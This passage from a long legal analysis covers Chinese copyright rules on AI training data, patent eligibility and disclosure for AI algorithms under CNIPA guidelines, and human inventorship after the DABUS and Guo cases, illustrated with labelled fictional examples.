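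The Han Kun lawyers quote Du Changhui, a vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, who suggested a division by stage at a forum in 2025. Du favoured easier access to data during pre-training, the first and broadest stage, and stronger protection of rights once a service generates and spreads content. This division would be easier to apply than a list of factors, but it would not help the fox illustrator.

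### Article 24 and the missing exception

The opponents are right about the text of the statute. Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists twelve situations in which people may use a work without permission or payment, plus "other circumstances" provided for in laws or administrative regulations. The user must name the author and the work, and the use must not affect the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

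China's Copyright Law does not list AI training among the uses that need no permission. Individuals may use published works for their own study, and teachers and researchers may copy small quantities for their work. Neither exception fits a company that copies millions of works for a commercial product, and such a company could hardly name every author, as the exceptions require.

The Supreme People's Court tried to loosen the list in a 2011 opinion. For special cases in which a use was truly necessary for innovation and commercial development, it told judges to consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Cai and Qiu report that some scholars regard this as an open test borrowed from American law, while others think the factors only help judges interpret the listed situations. The narrower reading is safer because the 2011 opinion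 has the same Fa Fa prefix as the Opinions and cannot add an exception to a statute.

Scholars who favour the open test point to the novelist Wang Xin's case against Google. The Beijing courts accepted that showing short extracts from her book could be fair use, but held that scanning the whole book infringed her copyright. Building a dataset is closer to scanning a whole book than to showing extracts.

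The Hangzhou court's remark that training could be fair use has the same weakness. The judges considered whether training interferes with normal exploitation of the works or harms the owner, but they didn't identify a listed situation that covers it. They also relied on the lack of evidence of harm, although Article 59 requires a defendant who claims an exception to prove that it applies.

The State Council could fill the gap without amending the Copyright Law, because Article 24 allows exceptions in administrative regulations. The National Copyright Administration's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes revising the law's implementing regulations and drafting copyright rules for generative AI, as Huang Liling (黄莉玲, 2026) reports for the Southern Metropolis Daily. CADE's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* (2026) adds that the plan proposes a fair use system for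 training data. The revised regulations would be a better place for an exception than the AI rules, because rules issued on the administration's own authority would rank too low to create one.

The journal article *人工智能数据训练的合理使用路径证成* (2025) would also accept a judicial interpretation. That might be faster, but the court would still have to explain how training fits a list that does not include it.

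### The 2023 measures and the 2026 interpretation

The Interim Measures on generative AI services require providers to use training data and base models from lawful sources and not to infringe other people's intellectual property. A provider breaches the second duty only if the training infringes a right, and the Copyright Law determines whether it does. The lawful-source requirement is a further condition. Cai and Qiu regard training on illegally obtained works as infringement and consider possible exceptions only for works that the developer obtained lawfully.

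Many websites post notices forbidding the use of their content for AI training. China has no statutory opt-out that would make such a notice binding on developers. Chambers suggests that a notice can still be evidence of what the owner wanted and what the developer knew, which could matter when a court assesses fault.

The amended interpretation on copyright disputes, in force since 1 September 2026, changes the fair use rules only for artworks in public places. The old Article 18 applied to works in "outdoor" public places. According to *9月1日起施行 最高法发布著作权民事纠纷司法解释修改决定* (The Beijing News 新京报, 2026), the Supreme People's Court deleted "outdoor" to match the 2020 Copyright Law, which also covers places such as galleries and exhibition halls.

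Someone who draws, photographs or films an artwork in a public place may later use the result in a reasonable way and to a reasonable extent. A new condition forbids installing, displaying or publicly disseminating the result "in the same way" without the owner's permission. The court added it so that the wider exception would not discourage artists from exhibiting.

None of this covers training in general. The rule benefits the person who photographs a sculpture, who may also own a separate copyright in the photograph. Both points weaken the argument a developer might make that training on visitors' photographs is a reasonable further use of them.

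Under the amendments, the court also treats a work as made public once it is open to unspecified people, even if an infringer disclosed it. A leaked manuscript can therefore count as public, but that does not entitle a developer to copy it.

The court also confined the statutory licence for reprinting articles to printed newspapers and periodicals and to digital editions with the same content and layout. Websites that republish articles from newspapers or from each other must get permission and pay, as Cao Yin (2026) reports in *SPC bolsters copyright protections*. A developer who buys articles from a news portal should check where the portal got them, because a portal that republished an article without permission has no right to license it for training.

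### Suits over training

The Chinese case that most directly raises the question concerns Trik AI, an image tool connected with the social media platform Xiaohongshu. Four illustrators sued, alleging that the tool's makers had trained it on their works without permission. The Beijing Internet Court held a hearing in June 2024. Cai and Qiu's survey of late November 2026 includes no judgment in the case.

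A platform that trains on its users' posts may have a defence that other developers lack, because its terms of service may contain a licence. The Civil Code requires a company to draw attention to standard terms in which the other party has a major interest. If the company does not, and the other party misses or misunderstands such a term, that party can argue that the term is not part of the contract. Even if the term is part of the contract, a general permission to display and promote posts would be a weak basis for training a tool that competes with the people who posted them.

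Choosing a remedy could also be difficult. If the infringement consists of stored copies, a court can order their deletion, but that won't change the trained model. Retraining it without the illustrators' pictures could cost far more than the pictures are worth, so a court might prefer to award damages.

Other rights holders have objected to training as well as output. One was Shanghai Xinchuanghua, the claimant in the Hangzhou Ultraman case according to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. The video platform iQiyi also sued the Shanghai AI company MiniMax over both training and output, in a dispute that became public in January 2025.

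Since 1 November 2025, the internet courts have kept only four types of case, including disputes over domain names and online shopping contracts, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction* (2025). Copyright is not one of the four, so most new claims will go to other courts. Judges with less experience of AI will decide many of the next training disputes, and their rulings may well diverge before an appeal court settles the issue.

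### Why the drafters could agree on personal information

Article 6 of the Opinions generally permits developers to train models on personal information that is lawfully public. For example, a crawler may collect a painter's biography and paintings from the same website. Article 6 covers the painter's name and career, but the Opinions contain no rule about the paintings.

The drafters had a statutory basis for Article 6. The Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law already allow reasonable processing of information that a person has disclosed or that is otherwise lawfully public, unless the person expressly refuses. The Personal Information Protection Law also requires consent if the processing has a major effect on the person's rights and interests. The court only had to apply these rules to training, whereas for copyright it would have had to add to the closed list in Article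 24.

Publication also weakens the painter's privacy interest more than the copyright interest. Once the painter has put a career history online, little of it is left to keep private. Copyright, however, exists largely so that authors can publish their work and still earn from it. There is a market for licences to use paintings, but hardly anyone charges for the facts of a public biography.

Permission to train does not cover every later use. Newsgd reports that the Opinions prohibit using AI to create or distribute recognisable digital replicas of people, including their faces and voices, without their consent. This resembles Du's suggestion for copyright, which combines easier access to training data with stricter control of outputs.

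Some performers also want control over training. The Han Kun lawyers describe a statement in which the actors' committee of a Chinese broadcasting federation demanded written authorisation before anyone collects or uses actors' images and voices. The statement has no legal force, but it suggests that Article 6 will not end the argument over public recordings of well-known people.

### What a developer reveals by defending itself

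The uncertainty about training also affects lawsuits about output. The records a developer must produce under Article 12's evidence rule may prove that it copied the claimant's work, and many other works, without a licence.

In the invented dispute about Lin's otter, Yunhe's index contained 46 pictures of Dudu from a sticker website. Suppose Yunhe copied them without a contract with the website. Lin sued over the otters the service generated, but can add a claim for the 46 stored copies because Chinese procedure allows new claims until the end of the court debate. The added claim could succeed even if the judge decides that the generated otters are not similar enough to Dudu.

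Other artists on the website may also have claims. A confidentiality order would prevent Lin from sharing the index with them, but the judgment might name the website. The three-year limitation period would probably not yet have begun for artists who had no reason to suspect Yunhe.

When a court cannot determine the copyright owner's loss, the infringer's profit or a suitable licence fee, the Copyright Law lets it award between 500 and 5 million yuan. If a court awarded the minimum for each of 10,000 works, Yunhe would owe 5 million yuan (about 700,000 dollars), whereas Tab had to pay 10,000 yuan.

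Yunhe could withhold the index, but the judge may then presume that its model was trained on Dudu. It could instead admit the copying and argue only about fault and damages. This would avoid most of the disclosure, but Yunhe would probably have to stop generating the otter. That may be the cheapest course in a small case, and some developers will settle for the same reason. Giving the court an incomplete list of sources would be dangerous, because providers must also disclose their sources to regulators during inspections, and the court could compare the two lists.

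A search limited to Dudu would protect Yunhe against the other artists, but it cannot hide that Yunhe copied Dudu, the fact Lin needs for the added claim.

Disclosure would prove that Yunhe made copies, but the judge would still have to decide whether Yunhe needed permission. A judge who shares the Hangzhou court's view of training might give the index little weight, while one who treats Article 24 as a closed list would probably find for Lin on the stored copies. Yunhe has to decide whether to disclose before it knows which view the judge will take.

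Li An's proposal would ease this dilemma by combining fair use for general training with a duty to disclose copyright information about the training data. Yunhe could then produce its index without exposing itself to thousands of claims, and artists could find out whether developers had respected their reservations. Under present law, a developer can safely disclose its sources only if it has licences for the works or their copyright has expired.

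## A patent application for an AI algorithm

Copyright protects the code of an AI system but not the method behind it, so a competitor can write a different program that does the same thing. A patent can stop that competitor by giving its owner the exclusive right to use the invention commercially for up to 20 years from filing. In return, the owner must describe the invention publicly.

An application to CNIPA consists mainly of a specification, which explains how the invention works, and claims, which define in numbered sentences what others may not do without permission. The examiner checks whether the invention is a kind that patents can protect, whether it is new and inventive, and whether the specification explains it well enough.

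Article 14 of the Opinions covers patent eligibility and the specification. According to An Ranran, courts should treat an AI-related invention as eligible if it uses technical means that follow natural laws, solves a technical problem and achieves a technical effect consistent with those laws. Article 14 excludes inventions that violate the law or social morality, harm the public interest, or involve no substantive human contribution.

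### Why mathematics alone is not eligible

The Patent Law bars patents on "rules and methods for mental activities", such as the rules of a game. CNIPA's guidance on AI patent applications, published for trial use in December 2024, puts abstract mathematical theories and algorithms in this category. A separate provision also requires every invention, including one that uses AI, to be a "technical solution", meaning a set of technical means that use natural laws to solve a technical problem.

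The same formula can work in many fields, which is a good reason to exclude it from patent protection. Someone who held a patent on the basic procedure for training neural networks would control its use in image recognition, translation and weather forecasting, along with uses nobody had thought of yet.

### One training method in four claims

Suppose an invented company, Heshan, has designed a new loss function, a formula that measures how wrong a network's answers are. Training reduces the loss L by adjusting the network's parameters θ in many small steps:

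θ(new) = θ − η∇L(θ)

The term ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way, and η sets the size of the step. Heshan's formula gives extra weight to the examples the network gets most wrong, so training needs half as many steps.

Heshan first claims a method of training a general neural network with this loss function. CNIPA's guidance contains almost the same example and treats it as an abstract algorithm. Faster training does not make the claim patentable, because the claim has no technical feature.

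The company then adds a computer to the claim, with a memory that stores the instructions and a processor that reads them and trains the network. The hardware means the claim is no longer purely a mental method, but it still fails the second test. CNIPA regards the memory and processor as only ordinary carriers for the algorithm, and doesn't consider better training a technical problem in itself. Halving the number of steps saves computing time, but it would do so on any machine, because nothing in the formula depends on how the computer works.

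In a third version, Heshan claims the use of its method to train a network that recognises and classifies images. Image data have a definite technical meaning. The claim is eligible if a specialist can see that the steps for processing image features are closely connected with recognising objects and produce a technical effect. But this claim is narrower, so a competitor who uses the same loss function to train a translation system does not infringe it, although Heshan could write further claims for text or audio.

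The fourth version concerns the computer's internal performance. Several processors can divide up the training, but they lose time exchanging results. Suppose four processors do the calculations in a quarter of the time but need six seconds for the exchange. A job that takes one processor 4 seconds then takes four processors 7 seconds, while a job that takes one processor 400 seconds takes four 106. In CNIPA's example, whenever the amount of training data changes, the method calculates the training time under each available plan and chooses the fastest. The method is eligible because it makes the hardware work better, even though the hardware itself stays the same.

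Heshan can make this last claim only if it has also invented a way of choosing between processors. Its loss function does not do this. The company must also describe that method in its original application, since later amendments cannot add new technical content.

Another example in the guidance links an algorithm even more closely to the hardware. The algorithm compresses a neural network for an accelerator made of memristors, components that store numbers as electrical resistance. Compression normally removes some of the network's numbers and rounds the rest. If the accelerator holds them in grids of 128 by 128, removing scattered numbers may leave every grid in use, so the algorithm chooses which numbers to remove based on the grid size. It also rounds the remaining numbers to powers of two (0.23 becomes 0.25, for example). The accelerator can then use less precise converters and fewer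 low-resistance components, which reduces its power consumption.

### Natural laws and economic laws

Many AI inventions predict something from data, and for these CNIPA asks what connects the data with the prediction. One eligible method in the guidance forecasts food safety risks by training a neural network on dated records of ingredients and contaminants. Microbes multiply as food ages, and ingredients can react with each other over time, so natural processes connect the dates with the risks.

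By contrast, CNIPA would refuse a method that predicts a region's economic climate from economic data and electricity use. The method may find a real and useful pattern, but the guidance says that the pattern follows economic laws rather than laws of nature.

Some of CNIPA's other examples don't fit this distinction easily. The guidance accepts an online customer service system that predicts demand and sends suitable requests to a chatbot when staff are overloaded, even though customers' behaviour, like a regional economy, is not a law of nature. The best explanation is probably that the system manages the load on a technical service, whereas the economic forecast only produces a number. An applicant with a prediction method would therefore do well to claim what a machine does with the prediction, if the invention includes that.

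Courts applied much the same test before the Opinions. China IP Law Update's *Supreme People’s Court Releases the Summary of Judgments* (2026) describes selected cases from the 3,146 that the national intellectual property court concluded in 2025. The judges held that an algorithm for a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly) may be patent-eligible if it is tailored to a specific application and its steps reflect the use of natural laws to solve a technical problem.

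### Inventions that break the law or offend morality

Article 5 of the Patent Law has long barred patents on inventions that violate the law or social morality or harm the public interest. Examiners used to apply it narrowly to AI, as Xu explains in *Analysing China’s stricter examination standards for AI-related patent applications*. CNIPA's Order No. 84 revised the examination guidelines, which since 1 January 2026 have made Article 5 a separate check for inventions that contain algorithms or business methods. Under the revised guidelines, a problem in how the system collects data, manages labels, sets rules or makes recommendations can be enough for a refusal.

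One new example is a sales system for mattress shops. Cameras record customers' faces and identify them, and the software works out which mattresses they really prefer. The Personal Information Protection Law allows this identification in public places only if public security requires it or the person gives separate consent. Selling mattresses does not serve public security, the customers would not notice the recording, and the application does not show that the data collection is lawful. CNIPA therefore refuses the patent.

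The other example is a method of training a driverless car to use pedestrians' age and sex to choose whom to hit when it cannot avoid a collision. The guidelines reject it because all human lives have equal value and choosing on this basis would reinforce prejudice. A system that considered only speed, distance and movement would avoid this objection, though it would still sometimes have to choose between people.

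The mattress example is more debatable. Under the Patent Law's implementing regulations, an invention does not violate the law merely because the law prohibits its use. The same cameras and software could be lawful with each customer's consent, so an applicant could argue that only the secret use is illegal. CNIPA's answer seems to be that this application describes only secret use. Refusing the patent also does not stop anyone from building the system, because only the Personal Information Protection Law does that.

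### Moving a known model to a new setting

An eligible invention must also involve an inventive step, meaning it must not be obvious to a specialist who knows the earlier technology. CNIPA compares the claim with the closest earlier document and asks whether anything would have led the specialist from that document to the claimed invention. Algorithm features count only if they work together with the technical features to solve the technical problem.

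The revised guidelines give the example of a method for counting ships. The developer marks the position and outline of ships in pictures, trains a deep-learning model on some of the pictures and tests it on the rest. An earlier document describes the same steps for counting fruit on trees. Ships and fruit look different, but the claim changes neither the training nor the model, so it lacks an inventive step.

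A method for grading scrap steel passes the test for inventiveness. An earlier document described a neural network that identifies the type of scrap. The new method grades scrap by average size from pictures of untidy, overlapping heaps, which requires working out the scrap's shape and thickness. To extract colour, edges and texture, the developers changed the number and arrangement of the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and the pooling layers, which condense them. These changes improved the grading, and nothing in the earlier technology suggested them.

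The 2024 guidance already included the ships example, so the 2026 revision mostly moved an existing approach into the formal guidelines. Under the 2024 guidance, examiners should also weigh how far apart the two settings are, whether earlier technology suggested the move, how difficult the move was, and whether it had an unexpected effect. A new setting is not enough for a patent if the developer overcame no technical difficulty in adjusting the model and got no unexpected result.

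According to Wu Xiaohui's *China: Parsing the role of unexpected effect in inventiveness assessment* (2026), the Supreme People's Court has since made clear that an inventive step does not require an unexpected effect. This is compatible with CNIPA's approach, because an applicant can instead show that moving the model required non-obvious changes. But an examiner would be wrong to reject a redesigned network merely because its accuracy was no better than expected.

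Adapting an algorithm to hardware can also make it inventive. In another example from the guidance, developers train an image network with fairly precise numbers and then fine-tune it with the less precise numbers that a small programmable chip can handle. The fine-tuning stage, which the earlier method lacked, lets the chip come close to the accuracy of a much larger system, and CNIPA accepts it as inventive.

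### Describing a model that nobody fully understands

The Patent Law requires a specification clear and complete enough for an ordinary practitioner in the field to carry out the invention. Article 14 of the judicial AI rules repeats this standard for AI, and a specification that meets it provides sufficient disclosure.

Neural networks make the standard harder to apply. Their internal reasoning is hard to explain, and CNIPA acknowledges that even someone with the same model and settings may struggle to reproduce the expected result. The disclosure rule in force from February 2020 called for an explanation of how the algorithm and the technical features worked together and what benefit this brought. The 2026 guidelines are more specific, and together with the 2024 guidance they suggest the following contents for an application.

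| What the applicant has improved | What the specification should normally contain |
|---|---|
| The structure of a model | The necessary modules, layers and connections, and what the model does; test results or analysis where needed |
| The training | The algorithms, each necessary step and the parameters needed for training |
| The use of a model in a particular field | How the model fits the setting, what goes in and comes out, and how the inputs relate to the outputs |

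Heshan would have to disclose its loss function and the settings that make it work. "Parameters" here most naturally means settings such as the step size η, not the millions of numbers in the trained network. The guidelines do not expressly require applicants to file those numbers or the training data, though a practitioner may need to know what kind of data to use.

Two new examples show how much detail a patent application needs. In one, a method extracts features from pictures of faces with a neural network that contains a spatial transformer, a component that finds and adjusts the relevant region of a picture. The specification omits the component's position in the network. CNIPA still considers the disclosure sufficient, because the neural network and the spatial transformer are both well known and the component can work in any position.

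The second method predicts cancer from blood tests and a photograph of the person's face. CNIPA finds the disclosure insufficient. Routine blood tests contain dozens of values, and the specification does not identify which ones matter or how to weight them. The link between facial features and cancer is uncertain except for a few cancers, such as facial skin cancer. The applicant also supplied no data showing that the method is more accurate than existing tumour markers, or clearly better than chance.

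Good data might not have been enough, because CNIPA also criticises the applicant for not recording or proving a causal relation between the inputs and the prediction. If every applicant had to prove causation, many medical models would be unpatentable, because they find reliable patterns that no doctor can yet explain. The guidelines' general rule requires only an "inherent relation" between inputs and outputs. A precise list of inputs, a full training method and convincing tests on new patients should satisfy that rule, since another team could then build the model and get the promised result. But an examiner who takes the cancer example literally might still ask for an explanation.

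### What CNIPA decides and what courts review

Only CNIPA can grant a patent or declare one invalid. An applicant whose application fails can ask CNIPA to re-examine it and then go to court. Someone who wants to invalidate a competitor's patent must also start at CNIPA. The courts can overturn CNIPA's decision and order it to make a new one. A judge in an infringement case normally has to accept the patent as valid until CNIPA decides otherwise.

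Courts can overturn CNIPA's decisions. The Supreme People's Court recently upheld a judgment against CNIPA, which had declared Novo Nordisk's patent on the drug semaglutide invalid. According to China IPR's *Post-Filing Data in Chinese Pharma Patents*, the court accepted experimental data from after the filing date because the technical effect could be derived from the original specification. An AI company might similarly use later tests to confirm accuracy that its application already made credible. Later tests would be unlikely to save the cancer application, because it never identified the relevant blood values.

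Examiners must follow the guidelines, but courts only take them into account and can depart from them where they conflict with the Patent Law. The 2024 guidance has less authority. CNIPA's explanatory note describes it as explaining policy under existing law, which is roughly what the Opinions do for judges.

Article 14 largely confirms examination practice on eligibility. Its three conditions closely follow the guidance, and its exclusions for illegality, immorality and harm to the public interest repeat Article 5 of the Patent Law. The main gain for applicants is that judges now have the same test in writing. If a claim as a whole meets the three conditions, a court should not uphold a refusal merely because the claim contains an algorithm.

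CNIPA's guidance treats human contribution mainly as a question of who may be named as inventor, and examiners normally do not check the name unless there is evidence that it is wrong. Article 14 of the Opinions also makes human contribution a condition of patent eligibility.

The wording on disclosure may also help applicants, since it requires only that an ordinary practitioner be able to carry out the invention. In a case like the cancer example, an applicant that had listed its inputs and tested its model properly could argue that the law does not also require it to explain why the model works. An Ranran's account mentions neither CNIPA's detailed list of modules and parameters nor the inventive-step test for moving a model. Courts will have to judge those parts of the guidelines under the Patent Law itself.

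CNIPA may soon change its practice again. Its deputy head Rui Wenbiao said on 29 July 2026 that the office would revise the AI guidance in due course and study whether AI-generated inventions can be patented and who may apply, Guangming Online (光明网) reported. The office also plans to improve its examination standards for fields such as brain-computer interfaces.

### Advice on drafting

Applicants have to plan for objections before they file. Heshan could put the image, audio and processor claims in its first application if it has worked out each version. If the examiner rejects the broadest claim, the company can rely on a narrower one. The guidance advises applicants to answer objections with features from the original documents and to explain how those features solve the technical problem.

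In *China's Revised Patent Examination Guidelines for AI*, Gray advises American lawyers who file in China to include a short compliance statement in every AI-related specification, covering lawful data collection, anonymisation and safeguards against unlawful discrimination. The statement must match the invention. Even with such a statement, the mattress system would be refused if its claims still described identifying customers without their knowledge.

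For the inventive step, Gray tells drafters to stop leading with the application scenario and instead describe what they changed in the model, training or data processing, and which technical problem each change solves. He also wants figures for accuracy, memory use or speed, and tests that remove one component at a time to show what it contributes. This advice would not have helped the makers of the ship counter, because they had made no such change.

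Gray says the specification should explain what each part that learns does, how the developers trained it, what data it receives and how it connects with the rest. He considers a diagram with three labelled boxes inadequate. Ordinary components need less detail. He suggests describing them with phrases such as "in some embodiments", so that the patent isn't limited to one version, but warns against calling a feature "routine". If that feature turns out to matter, an examiner can use the word as evidence that the feature was obvious.

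Companies also increasingly use AI to write applications, and *Navigating China’s regulatory provisions on AI use in invention-creating and patent-drafting activities* (Chen, 2026) discusses how practitioners can manage the risks. One risk is that AI can convincingly describe a step that the inventors never took. Examiners might not notice, but a competitor who tries to repeat the method and fails could use the false description to challenge the patent.

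### Whether to disclose at all

The more a specification has to reveal, the more attractive it becomes to keep the algorithm secret instead. CNIPA normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, before it is clear whether it will grant a patent. If Heshan's application described the loss function in full and contained only the first two claims, the company would probably lose the secret without getting a patent.

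The Han Kun lawyers Wu Lili and Zheng Tianyu (吴 and 郑, 2026) note that patents hardly cover datasets or pure algorithms. Trade secret protection covers more kinds of material, arises automatically and requires no publication, so they see it as an increasingly important route for AI companies. But they also note that an AI system combines many elements and works as a black box, which makes it unclear what exactly the secret covers. Relying on secrecy instead of a patent therefore creates its own problems of proof. It also gives no protection against a competitor who develops the same method independently.

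Another reason to hesitate over a patent is that it could be hard to enforce. A competitor who reads Heshan's application could use the method in its own data centre, where Heshan would have little chance of noticing. Patents are more useful for features that outsiders can detect, such as a chip's design or the behaviour of software that customers install.

Heshan might patent its way of choosing processors, which customers could discover from the software anyway, and keep the loss function secret. But if the choice of processors brings its benefit only with the new loss function, the specification has to disclose both.

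## The DABUS application: who counts as the inventor

Every patent application must name an inventor. In 2018 Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed two applications in Britain, for a food container and a flashing beacon, and named his AI system DABUS as the inventor of both. According to The Artificial Inventor Project, which argues for these applications, DABUS would have been the sole inventor if it had been a person. Thaler began in Britain because the patent office there can examine an invention before it considers who made it, and both applications passed that examination. He then combined them in an international application, whose Chinese part is numbered CN201980006158.0.

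CNIPA rejected the DABUS application, and a re-examination panel upheld the rejection in January 2024. WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026), a survey by the UN agency for intellectual property, lists the panel's three reasons. Applicants name an inventor to make clear who has rights in the invention. The inventor must therefore be a civil subject, meaning a person or organization that can hold rights under civil law. The Patent Law and its implementing regulations also require the inventor to be a natural person. The last reason is decisive, because companies are also civil subjects but cannot be inventors.

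The outcome was unsurprising because CNIPA had proposed barring AI inventors in draft guidelines in 2020, as National Law Review reported at the time. Han Kun lawyers Wu Lili, Wen Xin and Zheng Tianyu (2024) explain in *人工智能辅助发明的专利保护（一）* that the ban entered the examination guidelines in the late 2023 revision. Li and colleagues confirm that the version in force since January 2026 keeps it.

Thaler challenged the panel's decision in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. The case was still pending in September 2026, according to ip fray's *China's top court reinforces human-inventor rule*. His prospects have worsened since he sued, because the Opinions add a second obstacle that would remain even if a court let him name DABUS as the inventor.

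### Two rules with different consequences

The second obstacle is Article 14's exclusion of inventions without a substantial human contribution. An Ranran reports that the Opinions also require courts to recognise a person as the inventor if that person uses AI to complete an invention and makes a creative contribution to its substantive features.

The inventorship rule determines whether a particular person counts as an inventor, while the exclusion determines whether the invention is eligible for a patent. Suppose a junior chemist designed a compound with the help of a model, but the company named its research director, who only approved the budget. The company can correct the record and keep the patent. If the model did everything, no correction will help, because there is nobody to name and the invention is not eligible.

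By Thaler's own account, his application falls in the second situation. If he had named himself as the inventor and not mentioned DABUS, CNIPA would probably have accepted the form, since examiners seldom check the name. But he has told patent offices around the world that DABUS was the sole inventor, so he can hardly claim now that he made a substantial contribution.

German courts have been more accommodating. WIPO reports that the Federal Patent Court allowed an applicant to name a person "who caused the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention". In June 2024 the Federal Court of Justice held that a person can be the inventor if their contribution substantially influenced the overall success. Describing the person that way in China would be risky, because a competitor could read it as an admission that they only switched the system on.

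The two Chinese rules also use different words, which could leave a gap. An engineer who spends months building and testing a device that a model designed has arguably contributed substantially, but perhaps not creatively. Read literally, the rules would make the invention eligible for a patent but leave it without an inventor. Zhang Huibin and Wang Huaibin foresaw a similar problem in *AIGC對發明人認定標準的挑戰與應對* (2025), arguing that generative AI can produce inventions for which the existing standard finds no human inventor. They would lower the required contribution so that courts can find one. To offset this, they would raise the level of skill that CNIPA attributes to the ordinary practitioner, since practitioners now have AI too, and fewer inventions would then count as inventive.

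The second half of the proposal is essential because a lower threshold alone would let a company run a model overnight and patent hundreds of routine results in the name of whoever started the run. Less than six weeks after CNIPA announced its study of whether AI-generated inventions can be patented, the Supreme People's Court told judges that these inventions cannot be patented.

### The Supreme People's Court on inventorship

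The best guide to "creative contribution to the substantive features" is a dispute that did not involve AI. Eagle IP's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First Public Decision Defining China’s Inventorship Standard* (2026) sets out the facts.

In early February 2020 Guo, a critical care specialist and hospital vice-president, had the idea of treating COVID-19 with drugs that block the androgen receptor, a protein through which male hormones act on cells. On 8 February Guo's team sent research materials to a company in Suzhou that owned such a drug, proxalutamide. Guo also helped design the clinical trials, but the two sides never signed a collaboration agreement. The company later applied for a patent on using proxalutamide against COVID-19 and its variants, without naming Guo.

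During examination, CNIPA objected that an earlier publication had already disclosed the use against the original virus. On 16 September 2022 the company replied that the publication should not count, because it had appeared in the public interest during an emergency. Eagle IP thinks this argument had a good chance of succeeding. On 24 September CNIPA received a request to suspend the procedure because of the dispute over inventorship. On 10 October the company, which knew of the request, deleted the claims to which CNIPA had objected. The remaining claims covered only variants of the virus, and the company argued that Guo had contributed nothing to those.

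The trial court found that the company had changed its claims to get around Guo's contribution and had breached the duty of good faith. The Supreme People's Court upheld the judgment. It ordered the company to have Guo added to the patent within 30 days, to publish a correction on its website and social media for 30 days, and to pay the costs of the case.

Chinese patent law uses the term "substantive features" to define both inventiveness and inventorship, which caused the legal difficulty. An invention is inventive only if it has prominent substantive features compared with what others had already published. An inventor is someone who contributed creatively to the substantive features. *The Pine vs. The Cypress* (Lung Tin IP Attorneys, 2025) describes an earlier case in which courts in Guangdong treated the two uses of the term as the same. Yu, who claimed to be the inventor in that case,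 lost his claim when CNIPA declared the patent invalid during the appeal.

The Supreme People's Court held that finding the technical problem and forming the idea are often the start of an invention and can themselves be creative contributions. Judges should look at how the whole technical solution came about, not only at the features that distinguish the final claims from earlier documents. Guo's idea was the basis for the work on variants, so Guo was an inventor of the narrower patent too. This is the better reading, because the person who brought an idea to the project is the same even if an old document found during examination shows that the idea was not new.

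Lung Tin IP Attorneys read the court as requiring an inventor to contribute substantively to the technical solution itself. If judges apply that reading to AI, the test for an inventor will be nearly the same as the test for the exclusion.

### The difference from American law

American law also requires a human inventor, and Thaler lost there too. But American law determines inventorship claim by claim. An inventor must have helped to conceive at least one claim. Conception means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention.

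Suppose two engineers develop a folding bicycle. One devises a new hinge and the other a coating that protects it, and the application has one claim for each. If the company drops the coating claim, it must remove the second engineer as an inventor on the American patent. In China, that engineer may well remain an inventor if the coating is part of the technical concept in the original application. Eagle IP therefore warns American companies not to remove inventors in China just because they have removed them in the United States.

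Guo might also have won in the United States, since treating a variant with proxalutamide still involves the idea of using the drug against the disease. But the company's argument would have been stronger there, because that idea was already public when the company filed and only the use against variants remained in the claims.

The Chinese approach suits people who work with AI. A scientist's most original step may be choosing which mechanism to target, before prompting the model at all, and the final claims may describe only the molecule the model designed. A judge who looked only at those claims might miss the scientist's contribution.

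### Three chemists and a model

These questions will probably arise most often in drug research. The Han Kun lawyers Wu Lili, Li Ying and Wang Na (2024) report in *人工智能辅助发明的专利保护（二）* that patent applications connected with AI in medicine rose from just over 3,000 in 2015 to 57,000 in 2023 worldwide, and from just over 1,000 to 16,000 in China. The three chemists described next are fictional.

Peng suspects that a kidney disease gets worse when an enzyme attaches to another protein. She asks a model for molecules that block the point of contact without affecting the rest of the enzyme, and sets limits on their size and solubility. The model returns 2,000 candidates. Peng rejects many of the highest-ranked ones because they contain a structure that she knows tends to damage the liver, then tests 15 others and finds one that works.

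Peng is clearly an inventor. Like Guo, she supplied the idea of how to treat the disease, and she also used her own judgment to choose among the results. The case would be harder if the point of contact were already well known and she had just tested the 15 molecules with the highest scores. She would then have defined the task in the usual way and let the model rank the answers, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

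Rao types "find a drug for this kidney disease" into a model. The model picks the enzyme, designs a molecule and describes how to make it, and Rao's employer files the result as a patent application. Rao is clearly not an inventor. Lung Tin IP Attorneys distinguish a person who states a need from one who offers an insight into how to meet it. In their example, a company that orders a compressor that uses half as much energy does not become the inventor when its contractor develops one with magnetic levitation. Rao is in the same position as that company, with a machine as the contractor. A longer prompt would not make Rao an inventor if it only added wishes about price, taste and shelf life.

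Someone else might still qualify. WIPO notes that different people may design the algorithm, choose the training data, run the model and check its output, and that more than one of them may be an inventor, depending on the patent's claims. A specialist who trained a model to find blockers for this enzyme could have a good case, but the developer of a general chatbot would have a weak one because they never considered the disease. If nobody qualifies, the exclusion applies and the employer gets no patent.

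Mei first makes Rao's molecule by a known method and confirms in standard tests that it works. This probably doesn't make her an inventor, because under the implementing regulations, people who do only auxiliary work are not inventors, and WIPO gives routine experiments as an example of help that does not substantially contribute to the inventive concept. Mei then discovers that stomach acid destroys the molecule. She replaces the weak bond with a stronger one so that patients can take the drug as a tablet.

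Mei is an inventor of the improved molecule if finding the right replacement took real thought, but the answer is uncertain if any trained chemist would have made the same change. Eagle IP reads the Guo judgment to mean that a contribution may be enough even if it is neither new nor inventive, but a court could also see a routine adjustment as auxiliary work. A court would probably be more willing to recognize Mei as an inventor if the change turned an unusable molecule into a usable drug and appeared in the claims.

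If the employer claims both molecules, Mei may count as an inventor of the patent as a whole under the Guo approach. But CNIPA normally assesses eligibility claim by claim, so a competitor could argue that no human contributed to the claim for Rao's original molecule. The employer should therefore give Mei's version its own claim, which may survive if the broader one fails.

### What to record

The evidence in Guo's case predated the application and included WeChat messages, research proposals and jointly published articles, according to Lung Tin IP Attorneys. The firm advises companies to document a project from the first description of the problem to the final experiments, and to record who had each idea, not just who led the team. A company that uses AI also has to be able to separate its employees' ideas from those the model generated.

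| Stage | What to keep | What it can help to prove |
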